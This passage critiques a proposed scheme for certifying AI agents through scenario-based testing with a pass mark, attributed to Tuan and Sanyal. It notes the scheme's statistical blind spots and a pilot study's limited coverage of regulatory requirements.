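Here |S| is the number of scenarios and θ is the pass mark. Tuan and Sanyal present this as a design requirement, not a theorem. An agent that passes receives a Trust Certificate tied to its exact version, with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected.

This is a reasonable rule for dividing up a testing budget. When nobody will check an agent's actions in advance, its mistakes are more likely to take effect, so finding them in testing is worth more. Besides the autonomy level, the certificate refers to a written list of permitted actions, subject areas and rules that must always hold.

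The rule still can't establish that the agent is secure at any level. A pass mark of 99% on 1,000 scenarios allows ten failures, and all ten could be leaks. Extra scenarios add little if they repeat the same attack. The rule would also require fewer tests for the drafting assistant than for the standing one, even though the drafting assistant can read the whole mailbox and the standing one reads a single message.

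A large set of test scenarios can still miss many requirements. In the pilot study, Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 scenarios and compared them with 125 regulatory requirements in finance, insurance and healthcare. Their method, which derives scenarios from a formal description of an industry's concepts and rules, covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around imaginary customers. After correction for multiple comparisons, their method had no significant advantage over asking a model to write the scenarios.
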